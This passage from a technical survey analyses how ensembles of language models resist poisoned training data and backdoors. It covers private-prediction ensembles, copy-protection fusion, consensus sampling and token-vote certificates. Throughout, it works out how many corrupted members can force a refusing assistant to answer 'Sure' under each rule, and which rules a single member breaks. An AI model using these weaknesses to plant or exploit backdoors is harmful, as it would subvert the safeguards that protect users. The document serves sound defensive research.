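A later test was less favorable to PMixED, though it did not include AdaPMixED. In September 2026, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani retrained PMixED on a smaller Wikipedia collection with 8 to 32 members. It kept at most 56% of the improvement its members gave without privacy protection, and less for longer outputs. The researchers' own method, which is based on a different definition of privacy, kept 98%. They too used GPT-2, so all these perplexities are a poor guide to how much the protocols would worsen predictions with current models.

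### Private records in prompts instead of training

The newer protocols often train no members. *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2024) gives one unchanged model a batch of prompts, each containing a different private record and a request for similar text. The model continues the same draft from every prompt, one token at a time. The "members" are copies of one model reading different records, so poison in that model's training data reaches all of them, as it would with any shared base model.

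The protocol also differs in averaging logits, the raw scores that a model computes for every token and then converts to probabilities. Amin and colleagues shift each prompt's logits so that the highest equals a constant $c$, raise any below $-c$ to $-c$, and average them. They turn the average into probabilities at temperature $\tau$ and draw the token. When a prompt without private data leads to nearly the same distribution, they draw the token from that prompt's distribution instead, which adds nothing to the privacy loss.

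For averaged logits, the clipping gives a different bound in place of $k/N$, which does not apply. In a batch with an expected size of $s$ records, one inserted record can multiply the odds of any token against any other by at most $e^{2c/(s\tau)}$. This factor is about 1.04 at $s=250$, $c=10$ and $\tau=2$, settings that gave good results. Ten planted records in one batch can multiply the odds by about 1.5. A token with a probability of one in a million would stay below two in a million, whereas ten corrupted members in a plain average of 250 members' probabilities could raise it to 4%. However, the factor grows exponentially with the number of planted records, and a hundred could multiply the odds by about 55.

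With Gemma 1.1 2B, a small Google model, this method generated thousands of synthetic examples, while earlier methods had generated fewer than ten. At $\varepsilon=1$, a GPT-3 model with 64 synthetic news items in its prompt classified 78.7% of test items correctly, compared with 84.7% for 64 real items and 24.8% for none. Private fine-tuning still produced better training data. *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar blend of public and private tokens, with the same gap to private fine-tuning and the same cost per token.

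Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, adapt clipped logits to systems that look up documents before answering. They group the private documents by topic, write one synthetic text per group, and let the system search only those texts, so additional questions cause no further privacy loss. On questions about invented diseases, three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters answered 61% to 67% correctly at $\varepsilon=10$, and 85% to 87% when they could search the real records. The method of Amin and colleagues scored zero because it kept only what the records had in common. The new method also failed almost completely for diseases that appeared in at most 30 records. Any rule that stops a few planted records from changing an answer will also tend to suppress a true fact that only a few records contain.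 A document can belong to several groups, so one planted record may influence several synthetic texts.

### What the pull towards a public model does against poisoning

The table shows the highest probability of opening with "Sure" that the attacker can achieve under each rule as they control more members of the same 20-member assistant. The last column uses PMixED's pull with the numbers from the example above, and every member takes part.

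| Members corrupted | Plurality vote | Plain average | Average after the pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0% | 6% | 1.5% |
| 6 | 0% | 31% | 4% |
| 7 | 100% | 36% | 5% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 12% |

As the attacker controls more members, the vote gives complete protection up to a threshold and none beyond it, while the plain average gets steadily worse. Pulling each member toward the public model also caps each token's probability, even if the attacker controls every member, because each member must stay close to the public model on its own. If the public model gives a token probability $q$, the token's averaged probability is at most $(q\,e^{\beta\alpha})^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$, and the exact cap is often lower.

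This protection depends entirely on the public model. If that model contains a backdoor, the pull draws clean members towards the backdoor as well. The ceiling also helps little when the harmful token is already likely under the public model. If the public model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5 in answer to a factual question, the same limit lets a corrupted ensemble raise that probability to 0.79.

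The same ceiling applies to useful knowledge. If all 20 members have learned the name of a new product and the public model assigns it a probability of 1 in 10,000, the ensemble will write the name less than 1% of the time. A looser limit would let the ensemble write the name more often, but it would also raise the ceiling for the attacker.

### Why privacy for one record is not a certificate against several

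Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the output, and a defence against poisoning needs the same kind of limit. But an attacker may change $k$ records, which weakens the guarantee. If one change can make an output up to $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, $k$ changes can make it up to $e^{k\varepsilon}$ times as likely, because the factors multiply, and $\delta$ grows as well.

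At $\varepsilon=0.1$, four changes can raise the probability of a reply by a factor of at most 1.5. At $\varepsilon=8$, a single change could raise the probability of a harmful reply from 1 in 10,000 to 30%. Two changes allow a factor of almost nine million, so the guarantee no longer limits that probability. This $\varepsilon$ covers 1,024 tokens together, and the limit for any single token is much tighter. PMixED counts a whole shard as one change, however many poisoned examples it contains, but four examples in four different shards still count as four changes.

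The $k/N$ bound also depends on how the data is split. SubMix and PMixED divide it into parts of equal size, so inserting one example can move others into different shards. Levine and Feizi's hash avoids this problem, and Amin and colleagues suggest a hash for assigning prompts to batches. To get the bound from SubMix or PMixED, an operator would have to change how the data is split and make training deterministic.

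Some privacy guarantees do not need disjoint shards. In the method of Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, each record helps train 64 of the 128 models. The system secretly chooses one model and adds noise to its prediction. A poisoned record therefore has an even chance of having helped train the chosen model.

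## Releasing only what several members would say

In a plain average of 20 members, a passage that only one of them has memorised can begin about one reply in twenty. An agreement rule gives a token or a response high probability only if several members do. Researchers first developed such rules for copyright, to deal with members that have memorised too much. Some of these rules do worse than averaging against a member that an attacker controls.

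### Near access-freeness

To prove copyright infringement in the US, a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the copy is substantially similar to it. A coincidental resemblance does not infringe. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turn this into a condition on a model. Let $\text{safe}_C$ be a model trained without access to the work $C$. A model $p$ is near access-free on a prompt $x$, with a limit of $b$ bits, if for every protected work $C$ and every output $y$

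$$p(y\mid x)\le 2^{b}\,\text{safe}_C(y\mid x)$$

The same factor limits the total probability of all outputs that resemble $C$. A model that wasn't trained on a particular novel has almost no chance of producing a page of it, so copying remains very unlikely even with a limit of 20 bits, which lets that probability grow by a factor of about a million. That limit is too loose for privacy, because a few leaked bits may be enough to reveal a diagnosis.

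Training a separate safe model for every protected work would be far too expensive. The CP-Δ algorithm (CP stands for copy protection) needs only two models, $q_1$ and $q_2$, trained on disjoint shards. If each work is in only one shard, one of the two models has never seen it. The algorithm gives each output the lower of its two probabilities and rescales:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\min\{q_1(y\mid x),\,q_2(y\mid x)\}}{Z(x)}$$

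The divisor $Z(x)$ is the sum of these minimums over all outputs, which equals one minus the total variation distance between the two models. The combined model makes any output at most $1/Z(x)$ times as likely as the model that never saw the work does, so $b$ is at most $\log_2(1/Z(x))$. A second version uses the geometric mean, $\sqrt{q_1q_2}$, instead of the minimum. If a work may appear in up to $m$ training examples, training one model on each of $m+1$ shards guarantees that at least one model has not seen it.

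Suppose two models each output their own memorised poem half the time and the same ordinary text otherwise. The minimum of their probabilities is zero for both poems and half the usual probability for everything else. After rescaling, the combined model produces only ordinary text. Here $Z$ is 0.5 and the limit is one bit.

The definition has gaps even for copyright. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still enable verbatim copying. The limit applies only to a single prompt that is independent of the training data, so it does not cover a series of prompts or a prompt built from the ideas in a protected work.

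### Why checking each token is not enough

Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response, so Vyas and colleagues applied CP-Δ to one token at a time. They trained pairs of small language models on disjoint parts of a web corpus, and the combined models predicted text slightly better than either model alone. For the larger pair, the limit for the minimum averaged 0.23 bits per token, compared with about 3.2 bits of uncertainty per token.

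These averages come from ordinary text, and memorised passages behave differently. Suppose the first model has memorised a 100-token passage and gives each correct next token a probability of 0.999. The second model wasn't trained on the passage but gives each correct token a probability of 0.3, based on the tokens before it. The minimum of the two probabilities is 0.3 for the correct token, and the minimums for all other tokens add up to at most 0.001. After rescaling, the correct token has a probability of at least about 0.997.

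| Rule | Chance of writing all 100 tokens |
|---|---|
| First model alone | 90% |
| Second model alone | about $5\times10^{-53}$ |
| Minimum, applied to each token | at least 72% |

Taking the minimum over whole responses would limit the passage's probability to the second model's tiny probability divided by $Z$. But a minimum taken at each token doesn't account for how improbable the passage has already become under the second model.

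### Keeping the two models in balance

CP-Fuse, the method of Abad and colleagues, keeps that account. At every step it chooses the next-token distribution $p^*$ that minimises the larger of two penalties, one for each model $i$:

$$\min_{p^*}\;\max_{i\in\{1,2\}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p^*\,\|\,p^{(i)}\bigr)+\log\frac{p(y_{<t})}{p^{(i)}(y_{<t})}\right]$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(p^*/p^{(i)})$ over tokens drawn from $p^*$. It measures how far the new distribution is from that of model $i$. The second term compares the probability of the released prefix $y_{<t}$ under the combined model with its probability under model $i$. It is larger for the model that finds the text so far less likely, so the next token has to move toward that model. The solution always has the form

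$$p^*(w)\propto p^{(1)}(w)^{\alpha_t}\,p^{(2)}(w)^{\beta_t}$$

and a search over a small grid finds the two weights. Fixing both at one half would give the geometric mean, applied to each token.

By the balancing lemma, if the prefix is more likely under the first model than under the second, then either the text extended by the next token has the same expected log-probability under both models, or that token comes from the second model alone.

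In the 100-token example, suppose that only one other token is possible at each step. If the first four tokens follow the memorised passage, they are about 120 times as likely under the first model as under the second. That ratio is large enough that the next token comes from the second model alone, so the passage continues with a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.997.

To test this, Abad and colleagues split each of several data sets into two parts of 3,000 examples and fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on each part. They trained for 50 epochs (complete passes over the data) so that the models would memorise the examples. They then prompted the models with the beginnings of training examples and measured the longest stretch of output that matched the original exactly. The table gives this length in characters, averaged over the worst 5% of outputs, with a range for the two parts.

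| Model or rule | Python code | Mathematics abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the text | 1,394–1,470 | 1,398–1,571 | 1,142–1,316 |
| Geometric mean, applied to each token | 273–285 | 163–342 | 31–37 |
| CP-Fuse | 68–70 | 49–56 | 26–28 |
| Model that never saw the text | 43–45 | 31–42 | 23–26 |

Text generated with the fixed geometric mean became more likely under the model that had memorised the prompt than under the other model, while CP-Fuse kept the two likelihoods nearly equal. CP-Fuse's code and stories were about as good as those of the single models.

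For code, the protection is less complete than the match lengths suggest. One plagiarism detector, JPlag, scored CP-Fuse's programs at 0.03 out of 1, which Abad and colleagues call near "non-plagiarism". Another, Dolos, scored them at 0.70, compared with 0.35 to 0.40 for models that were not trained on the originals.

CP-Fuse also has no formal guarantee of how much it might copy. In an earlier version of the work, *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion*, Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) questioned how far near access-freeness gives meaningful guarantees for practical decoding. The problem is clearest with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. A memorised token with a probability of 0.4 will appear every time if every other token is less probable.

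The method also depends on keeping each work out of at least one shard. When a third of the stories were in both shards, the longest matches grew only from 26 to 48 characters, but at two thirds they reached 748. An attacker could exploit this by planting the same text in both shards, which makes it look like common knowledge.

### How one corrupted member forces a token

An attacker needs to poison only one shard. Suppose 19 clean members of the refusing assistant each give "Sure" a probability of 0.001, and an attacker controls the twentieth, which gives "Sure" a probability of 1 and every other token 0. The minimum across members is then 0.001 for "Sure" and 0 for every other token. Rescaling the minimums to sum to 1 gives "Sure" a probability of 1, so the ensemble always begins with "Sure".

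The same attack would raise the probability of "Sure" by only five percentage points under a plain average, and in the earlier vote the attacker needed seven members. Adding members does not make the minimum safer, because any one of them can force the token. Real models do not give exact zeros, but if the corrupted member leaves a total probability of one millionth for all the other tokens, "Sure" still gets 99.9%.

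An exact zero has the same effect on the geometric mean, but in a large ensemble a small nonzero probability does much less damage. CP-Fuse also fails if one of its two models is corrupted in this way. Any distribution that gives a token other than "Sure" nonzero probability has an infinite penalty, so the method must choose "Sure". The balancing lemma doesn't apply, because it assumes both models give every token nonzero probability.

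None of this violates near access-freeness. With $Z=0.001$, the definition allows an output to be 1,000 times as likely as under a clean member, so an output with probability 0.1% under that member can become certain. Rescaling causes the damage. Without it, "Sure" would keep its probability of 0.001 and the ensemble would release nothing in the other 99.9% of cases, so the attacker could block the output but not choose it.

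### Using the median

A less fragile rule ignores the extremes. For each token, it takes the median of the members' probabilities, which is an order statistic (a value picked by its rank), then rescales the results so the probabilities sum to 1. The table shows the resulting probability of "Sure" in a five-member ensemble where each clean member gives "Sorry" 70%, "I" 29.9% and "Sure" 0.1%, and each corrupted member gives "Sure" 100%.

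| Members corrupted | Minimum | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 100% | 20.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 100% | 40.1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 100% | 60.0% | 100% |

The median stays within the range of the clean members' values as long as most members are clean, but the example is favorable because the clean members agree perfectly. If they differ, two corrupted members can push the median for each token down to the lowest clean value or up to the highest. Rescaling then magnifies the remaining probabilities.

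Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, prove a limit that depends on how much the clean members agree. Let $S$ be a clean majority and $U$ any set of unsafe outputs. The overlap $\Delta(S)$ is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any member of $S$ gives. Then

$$p_{\text{median}}(U)\le\frac{1}{\Delta(S)}\sum_{i\in S}p_i(U)$$

If three clean members each give "Sure" a probability of 0.1%, the limit is about 0.3% when their overlap is 0.9 and 30% when their overlap is 0.01.

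### Consensus sampling

Nobody knows how to sample efficiently from the median over whole responses. Sampling from the minimum poses the same problem, and Vyas and colleagues had already found a way around it. They generated a complete output from a model trained on all the data, and released it only if its probability under that model was not too far above its probability under either shard's model. In a test with image models that had memorised two pictures, this rejected 3.5% of the outputs, and none of 2,000 released images copied either picture.

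Consensus sampling, which Kalai and colleagues published in November 2025, extends this approach to members that may be malicious. The operator sets $s$, the number of the $N$ members assumed to be safe, and $R$, the maximum number of attempts. Each attempt has three steps:

1. Pick a member at random and have it write a complete response $y$.
2. Compute the probability of $y$ under every member and sort the results from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)}(y)\le\dots\le p_{(N)}(y)$.
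3. Release $y$ with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ smallest values divided by the average of all $N$.

If all $R$ attempts fail, the algorithm abstains and gives no answer.

The probability that one attempt writes $y$ is the average over all $N$ members. Multiplying by the ratio in the third step cancels this average, so the chance that an attempt releases $y$ is simply the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities. That can't be higher than the average over $s$ clean members, whatever the corrupted ones do. With $R$ attempts, the risk is at most $R$ times as large:

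$$\Pr[\text{response in }U]\le R\cdot\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(U)$$

Here $p_{(i)}(U)$ is the $i$-th smallest of the members' own risks. The bound holds for every set $U$ at once, so nobody has to define in advance what counts as unsafe.

Suppose an ensemble has 20 members, with $s=16$ and $R=10$, and each clean member writes a harmful reply to some prompt once in 10,000 times. An attacker who controls four members can raise the ensemble's risk to at most one in 1,000, compared with about 20% under plain averaging. In effect, the clean members write ten responses, and the attacker can at most influence which one, if any, the ensemble releases. An attacker would have to plant a backdoor in more than four members to defeat the guarantee.

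The price is abstention. Let $Z$ now be the chance that a single attempt releases something. The algorithm abstains with probability $(1-Z)^R$. If most members are safe, Kalai and colleagues show that

$$\Pr[\text{abstain}]\le\left(1-\frac{\Delta_a(S)}{s}\right)^{R}$$

where $a=N-s$ and $\Delta_a(S)$ is the largest overlap among any $a+1$ of the safe members. For three members, two of them safe with an overlap of 0.2, the bound is $0.9^R$. Ten attempts could leave 35% of requests unanswered, and it takes 44 to bring the bound below 1%. The risk does not keep growing with $R$, however, because it can never exceed $1/Z$ times the clean average, which in this case is at most ten times. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other rule can lower both the abstention rate and the worst-case risk.

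They tested the algorithm on three sources of images. Two produced ordinary images with Janus-Pro-7B, an open model, and the third hid a made-up credit card number in images that looked ordinary too. Each row covers 30 prompts, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Method | Abstained | Released a hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0% (0–12%) | 33% (17–53%) |
| Consensus sampling, $R=1$ | 37% (20–56%) | 0% (0–12%) |
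| Consensus sampling, $R=2$ | 23% (10–42%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus sampling, $R=3$ | 10% (2–27%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus sampling, $R=4$ | 0% (0–12%) | 0% (0–12%) |

With 30 prompts, an observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of 12%. The setup was also unusually easy. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly, and the third gave its own image a probability of 1 and all others 0. These facts imply that $Z$ is one half and that the abstention rate should be 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6% in the four rows, which fits the results. Kalai and colleagues call the test a sanity check, and it does not show how often separately trained models would agree.

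### When members disagree

Members that differ only slightly at each step might still hardly ever agree on a long text. Suppose that at every step two clean members choose between the same two tokens, one with probabilities of 50% and 50%, the other with 64% and 36%. The geometric means of their probabilities for each token add up to 0.99. The overlap between their distributions over whole texts cannot exceed the product of these sums across all steps, which is below 0.7% after 500 tokens.

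If a third, corrupted member gives every ordinary response a probability of zero, a single attempt has at most half that chance of succeeding. Even with 300 attempts, more than a third of requests would go unanswered, and each attempt is a full 500-token response that all three members must score.

Real models might do better because they adapt to the preceding text. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model continuing a half-finished text tends to keep its punctuation style, even if the model would otherwise have used a different one. Still, they consider low overlap a central limitation. They expect the method to work best for constrained answers, such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas, and suggest training models to stay close to a small, trusted model so that the trained models overlap more.

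### Answering every time

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (December 2025) introduced Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. It keeps every rejected response along with its acceptance probability. If all $R$ attempts fail, it shortlists up to $s$ responses with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each one, it adds up the $N-s$ largest probabilities that members gave it, then releases the response with the highest total.

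The risk bound gains a second term:

$$\Pr[\text{response in }U]\le R\,\mu(U)+(1-Z)^R\rho(U)$$

Here $\mu(U)$ is the average risk of the safe members and $\rho(U)$ is the chance that the final selection picks an unsafe response. The paper treats the second term as negligible because $(1-Z)^R$ shrinks as $R$ grows. But in the 500-token example, $Z$ is so small that with ten attempts about 97% of requests would reach the final selection, where the guarantee offers almost no protection.

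The selection also favors an attacker, because a corrupted member can give its own response a probability of 1, far above what any clean member gives a long text. In the image test with $R=2$, consensus sampling should abstain on a quarter of requests. The new method would answer them all but release a hidden number on 22%. With $R=1$, it always releases its only candidate, which is the same as plain averaging.

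The paper's experiments used simulated unsafe members and counted a response as safe if it came from a safe member. The last column shows what remains after excluding safe responses and abstentions.

| Method and setting | From safe members | Abstained | From unsafe members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus sampling, unsafe minority | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| Reliable version, unsafe minority | 83% | 0% | 17% |
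| Consensus sampling, unsafe members collude | 1% | 83% | 16% |
| Reliable version, unsafe members collude | 68% | 0% | 32% |

Under the new method, safe members produced a larger share of the responses users received. But the number of responses from unsafe members roughly doubled, because the method answered requests on which consensus sampling would have abstained. An operator who needs an answer every time could instead fall back to a trusted model.

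## Extending vote certificates to a long output

Consensus sampling needs members that could plausibly write the same complete response, but token-by-token voting does not, because all its members continue one shared draft. The vote certificate for a stretch of text is the certificate of its least safe token.

### The minimum rule

Suppose the ensemble answers a prompt with the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_L$. At each position $i$, the members read the prompt and the prefix $y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}$, then vote. Levine and Feizi's theorem holds for any fixed input, including a prompt followed by a prefix. For the vote at position $i$, it gives a number $k_i$ such that an ensemble trained on any data set within $k_i$ changes of the original would also choose $y_i$, provided it read the same prefix.

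The whole text then survives

$$k_{1:L}=\min(k_1,\dots,k_L)$$

changes. The proof is by induction. Take any data set within that many changes, train the ensemble on it, and follow its reply:

1. Before the first token, the members read only the prompt, which is the same as before. The first vote survives the changes, so the ensemble writes $y_1$.
2. Suppose the ensemble has written $y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}$, as the original did. Every member now reads the original prefix. Members with unchanged shards vote as they did originally, and the certificate for position $i$ allows the others to vote for anything. The ensemble therefore writes $y_i$.

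Repeating the second step reaches $y_L$.

If each $k_i$ is exact, so is the minimum, because one more change to the data can flip the weakest vote. The output then differs at that token, if it hasn't already differed at an earlier one. Ghitu and Wicker's printed proof contains only this half of the argument, which shows that the guarantee can't exceed the minimum, while the induction shows that it is at least the minimum.

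The formula does not depend on the length of the reply. Poisoning happens once, before training, so an attacker who can corrupt four members corrupts the same four at all 200 positions. Each per-token certificate already allows for this. The certificates would hold even if a different four members were corrupted at every position, which no real attacker could arrange.

The second step requires clean members to repeat their votes exactly, and fixing the random seed may not be enough to ensure this. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that even greedy decoding can give different results across runs because of limited numerical precision. A clean member whose top two tokens are nearly tied could switch between them. In the worst case, this moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up, just as a corrupted member would. An operator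 who expects at most $u$ such members at any position can allow for them by requiring a margin of $2(k+u)+1$ instead of $2k+1$.

### A reply of ten tokens

The shop's 20-member assistant from the earlier example might complete its answer about opened laptops as "Yes, you can return it within 14 days." In each row, the last column gives the number of changes that the text survives up to and including that row's token.

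| Token | Votes | Runner-up | Margin | Vote survives | Text survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 14 | No, 4 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| , | 18 | full stop, 2 | 16 | 7 | 4 |
| you | 16 | we, 3 | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| can | 19 | may, 1 | 18 | 8 | 4 |
| return | 17 | bring, 2 | 15 | 7 | 4 |
| it | 13 | opened, 4 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| within | 15 | if, 4 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| 14 | 10 | 30, 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| days | 20 | none | 20 | 9 | 1 |
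| . | 16 | of, 4 | 12 | 5 | 1 |

All ten tokens are certified against one change. Only the prefix "Yes, you can return it within" is certified against two, three or four changes, because the vote on the number of days is close. Nothing is certified against five changes, because they could change the first token, "Yes".

With two changes, the attacker can turn "14" into "30". The unanimous vote for "days" does not restore the guarantee, because that vote followed "14" and nobody has counted the votes for what follows "30". "Days" would probably win there too, but the customer would still be told the wrong deadline.

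### How long the certified prefix was in tests

Ghitu and Wicker's stability experiment used the three 20-member HH-RLHF ensembles described earlier. They trained each member with direct preference optimization, a method that makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely than the other. Each member trained for 250 steps, one-twentieth of the 5,000 that a single model would have trained for.

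The table gives the share of first tokens that are certified, then the stability horizon, the average number of tokens in the certified prefix. The minimum rule works with any certified vote on the next token, including a run-off.

| Model and rule | $k=1$ | $k=3$ | $k=5$ | $k=7$ | $k=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, plurality | 94.6%, 6.14 | 83.2%, 2.82 | 70.2%, 1.44 | 58.5%, 0.74 | 45.5%, 0.50 |
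| OLMo-1B, run-off | 100%, 8.09 | 99.6%, 6.55 | 96.3%, 3.65 | 85.5%, 1.89 | 62.0%, 0.80 |
| Gemma2-2B, plurality | 86.3%, 5.75 | 66.2%, 2.55 | 45.2%, 1.26 | 26.8%, 0.59 | 9.6%, 0.25 |
| Gemma2-2B, run-off | 100%, 8.31 | 98.9%, 5.92 | 90.6%, 3.18 | 72.5%, 1.74 | 42.4%, 0.78 |
| Qwen1.5-4B, plurality | 91.8%, 6.30 | 79.7%, 3.46 | 67.4%, 2.08 | 50.2%, 1.22 | 22.5%, 0.45 |
| Qwen1.5-4B, run-off | 100%, 7.96 | 99.2%, 7.67 | 94.8%, 4.52 | 80.1%, 2.68 | 53.9%, 1.30 |

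The certified text is only about six to eight tokens long on average, even against a single poisoned example. Against five poisoned examples, it averages three to five tokens with a run-off and about one or two without one.

The horizons also look short next to the first-token figures. If every token had the same chance $p$ of being certified, independently of the others, the expected horizon in an endless reply would be

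$$p+p^2+p^3+\dots=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For OLMo-1B at $k=1$, $p$ is 0.9464 and the formula gives 17.7 tokens, almost three times the reported 6.14. Here is the same comparison for the other models and budgets, under plurality, with the formula's predictions in brackets.

| Model | $k=1$ | $k=5$ | $k=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 6.14 (17.7) | 1.44 (2.36) | 0.50 (0.84) |
| Gemma2-2B | 5.75 (6.30) | 1.26 (0.83) | 0.25 (0.11) |
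| Qwen1.5-4B | 6.30 (11.2) | 2.08 (2.07) | 0.45 (0.29) |

Part of the gap at $k=1$ may come from stopping early. Ghitu and Wicker give no maximum length for these replies, but there are signs that it was about ten tokens. The run-off certifies every first token at $k=1$, yet no horizon exceeds 8.31, and Qwen's horizon barely drops when the budget triples. In an appendix, they compare this experiment with another over "the first 10 tokens". With a limit of ten, the formula would give 7.5 tokens for OLMo-1B, which is much closer to 6.14.

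Differences between prompts lengthen the average horizon, so they can't explain the rest. If half the prompts had a 99% chance at every token and half had 90%, the average horizon would be 54 tokens, while the formula applied to the average chance gives about 17. The same effect probably explains why Gemma does better than predicted at high budgets, since the few prompts with a safe first token tend to be the ones where the members agree throughout.

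For OLMo-1B, later tokens do seem harder to certify than the first. At $k=9$, first tokens contribute 0.455 of the horizon of 0.50, and all later tokens together contribute 0.045. So at most one in ten prompts with a certified first token also had a certified second token, and a length limit could not cause that drop.

The way the votes were collected might affect how often the members agree. The main text describes members that vote one token at a time. But according to the appendix, each member generated its answer to a prompt only once, whatever the voting method, and the votes came from these stored answers. When members write separately, their answers soon stop matching position by position. If one writes "I'm sorry, but" and another writes "I'm very sorry, but", they can disagree at almost every position after "I'm".

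If this is how the experiment worked, the horizons apply to a different system, which outputs the most common token at each position of 20 separate replies. The certificates would be valid for that system without induction, though its text could be nonsense. They would not guarantee anything about an ensemble whose models share a draft, although those models would probably agree more often.

### Voting on phrases

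To reduce the waiting between tokens, Ghitu and Wicker also propose voting on phrases. Each member continues the shared prefix on its own for $m$ tokens, and the most common phrase wins. With $m=5$, a 60-token reply needs 12 rounds of voting instead of 60. The vote certificate applies to each phrase as it would to a token, and the minimum rule applies to the sequence of phrases.

The trouble is that two phrases count as the same only if every token matches. In the laptop example, the members might write these openings:

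| First five tokens | Votes |
|---|---|
| Yes, you can return | 6 |
| Yes, we accept returns | 5 |
| No, opened laptops cannot | 4 |
| Yes, opened laptops can | 3 |
| It depends on the condition | 2 |

The vote on the first token alone was 14 to 4 and survived four changes, but the vote on the phrase was 6 to 5 and survived none. If the 14 members had split over five wordings, with at most three votes for each, "No" would have won with four votes.

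Scattering can also help, if only the losing side's votes scatter. Suppose ten members write an identical phrase beginning with "Yes" and the other ten write ten different refusals that share a first token. The vote on the first token is a tie, but the "Yes" phrase wins by 10 to 1 and still wins after any four votes change. So a phrase certificate can be stronger or weaker than a token certificate, depending on which side's wording varies more.

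Ghitu and Wicker tested five-token phrases with OLMo-1B and Gemma2-2B on up to 25 tokens of text. The first two phrases were about as robust as under token voting, and the third to fifth were considerably more robust. They attribute this to the members' tendency to produce boilerplate, such as "I am sorry, I can't help you with that information." Small shards make this tendency worse. Agreement on boilerplate gives a high radius without making the assistant more useful, and under the minimum rule it can't extend a certified prefix that ended at an earlier phrase.

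Some methods outside security avoid the need for exact matches. In *Hit the Sweet Spot! Span-Level Ensemble for Large Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) let each of several models propose a span of a few words. All the models then score how surprising each proposal is, and the method picks the one with the lowest average score. Spans of one word worked best for code and factual questions, and spans of 16 words worked best for school mathematics, where the same step of reasoning can be worded in many ways. For example, after "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day", the models have little basis for choosing between "She eats" and "She bakes", whereas eight words show where each calculation is going.

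The method averages scores instead of counting votes, so a corrupted model can shift the result by more than a single vote could. Its filter removes the extreme scores for a span only if the highest is more than ten times the lowest. Xu and colleagues designed it to handle weak models, not malicious ones, and give no bound on an attacker's influence.

A safer way to save rounds is to draft ahead and then check. *When to Ensemble* (Yun, Ki and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that divide text into tokens differently. Combining such models at every token can make the output much worse. If the ensemble writes "So" as the start of "Sofia", a model trained with "Sofia" only as a single token gets an input unlike anything in its training and may continue with nonsense. On a set of mathematics problems, two models scored 72.4% and 74.8% alone but only 59.6% when combined at every token. The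 score rose to 77.6% when one model drafted several tokens, the other checked them in a single pass, and their predictions were combined only where this was both safe and necessary. In some of the paper's tests, fewer than 1% of tokens needed combining.

Members fine-tuned from one base model share its tokens, so they don't have the "Sofia" problem, but they could still use drafting. One member writes a draft, and every member reads it once and votes at each position. The ensemble keeps the draft up to the first token that loses its vote, replaces that token with the winner, and starts a new draft from there. Every released token has won a vote given the released tokens before it, so the minimum rule applies in full. A corrupted drafter could slow the system but couldn't change the text more than it could by voting.

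### One attacker and many prompts

An individual certificate assumes the attacker can choose the best members to corrupt for each prompt separately. In reality, the attacker has to choose once for all prompts. As Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, a model usually trains once and then answers many queries, so a single poisoned data set has to serve for all of them. A collective certificate uses this restriction to bound how many answers the attacker can change together.

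For example, five members might vote on three questions, A, B and C, with "yes" winning each vote by 3 to 2. Members 1, 2 and 3 support it on A, members 3, 4 and 5 on B, and members 1, 2 and 4 on C. Corrupting one supporter is enough to reverse an answer, so none of the three answers is individually certified against even one corrupted member.

| Member corrupted | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | changed | same | changed |
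| 2 | changed | same | changed |
| 3 | changed | changed | same |
| 4 | same | changed | changed |
| 5 | same | changed | same |

No single member can reverse all three answers, so the collective certificate guarantees that at least one of them stays the same, although it doesn't identify which one.

*Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) applies this idea to graph neural networks, against an attacker who alters the input and spreads a budget of changes over many predictions. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies it to poisoned training data. Bagging means training models on samples of the data and letting them vote.

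For disjoint shards, their calculation goes as follows. There are $P$ prompts and $N$ members, and $a_j$ is 1 if the attacker corrupts member $j$ and 0 otherwise. On prompt $i$, let $w_i$ be the winner and $g_{ic}$ its lead over a rival $c$, plus one if $w_i$ would win a tie. The largest number of answers that can change together is

$$M(k)=\max_{a_1+\dots+a_N\le k}\;\sum_{i=1}^{P}\mathbf 1\Bigl[\,g_{ic}\le\sum_{j=1}^{N}a_j\,\delta_{ijc}\ \text{ for some } c\neq w_i\Bigr]$$

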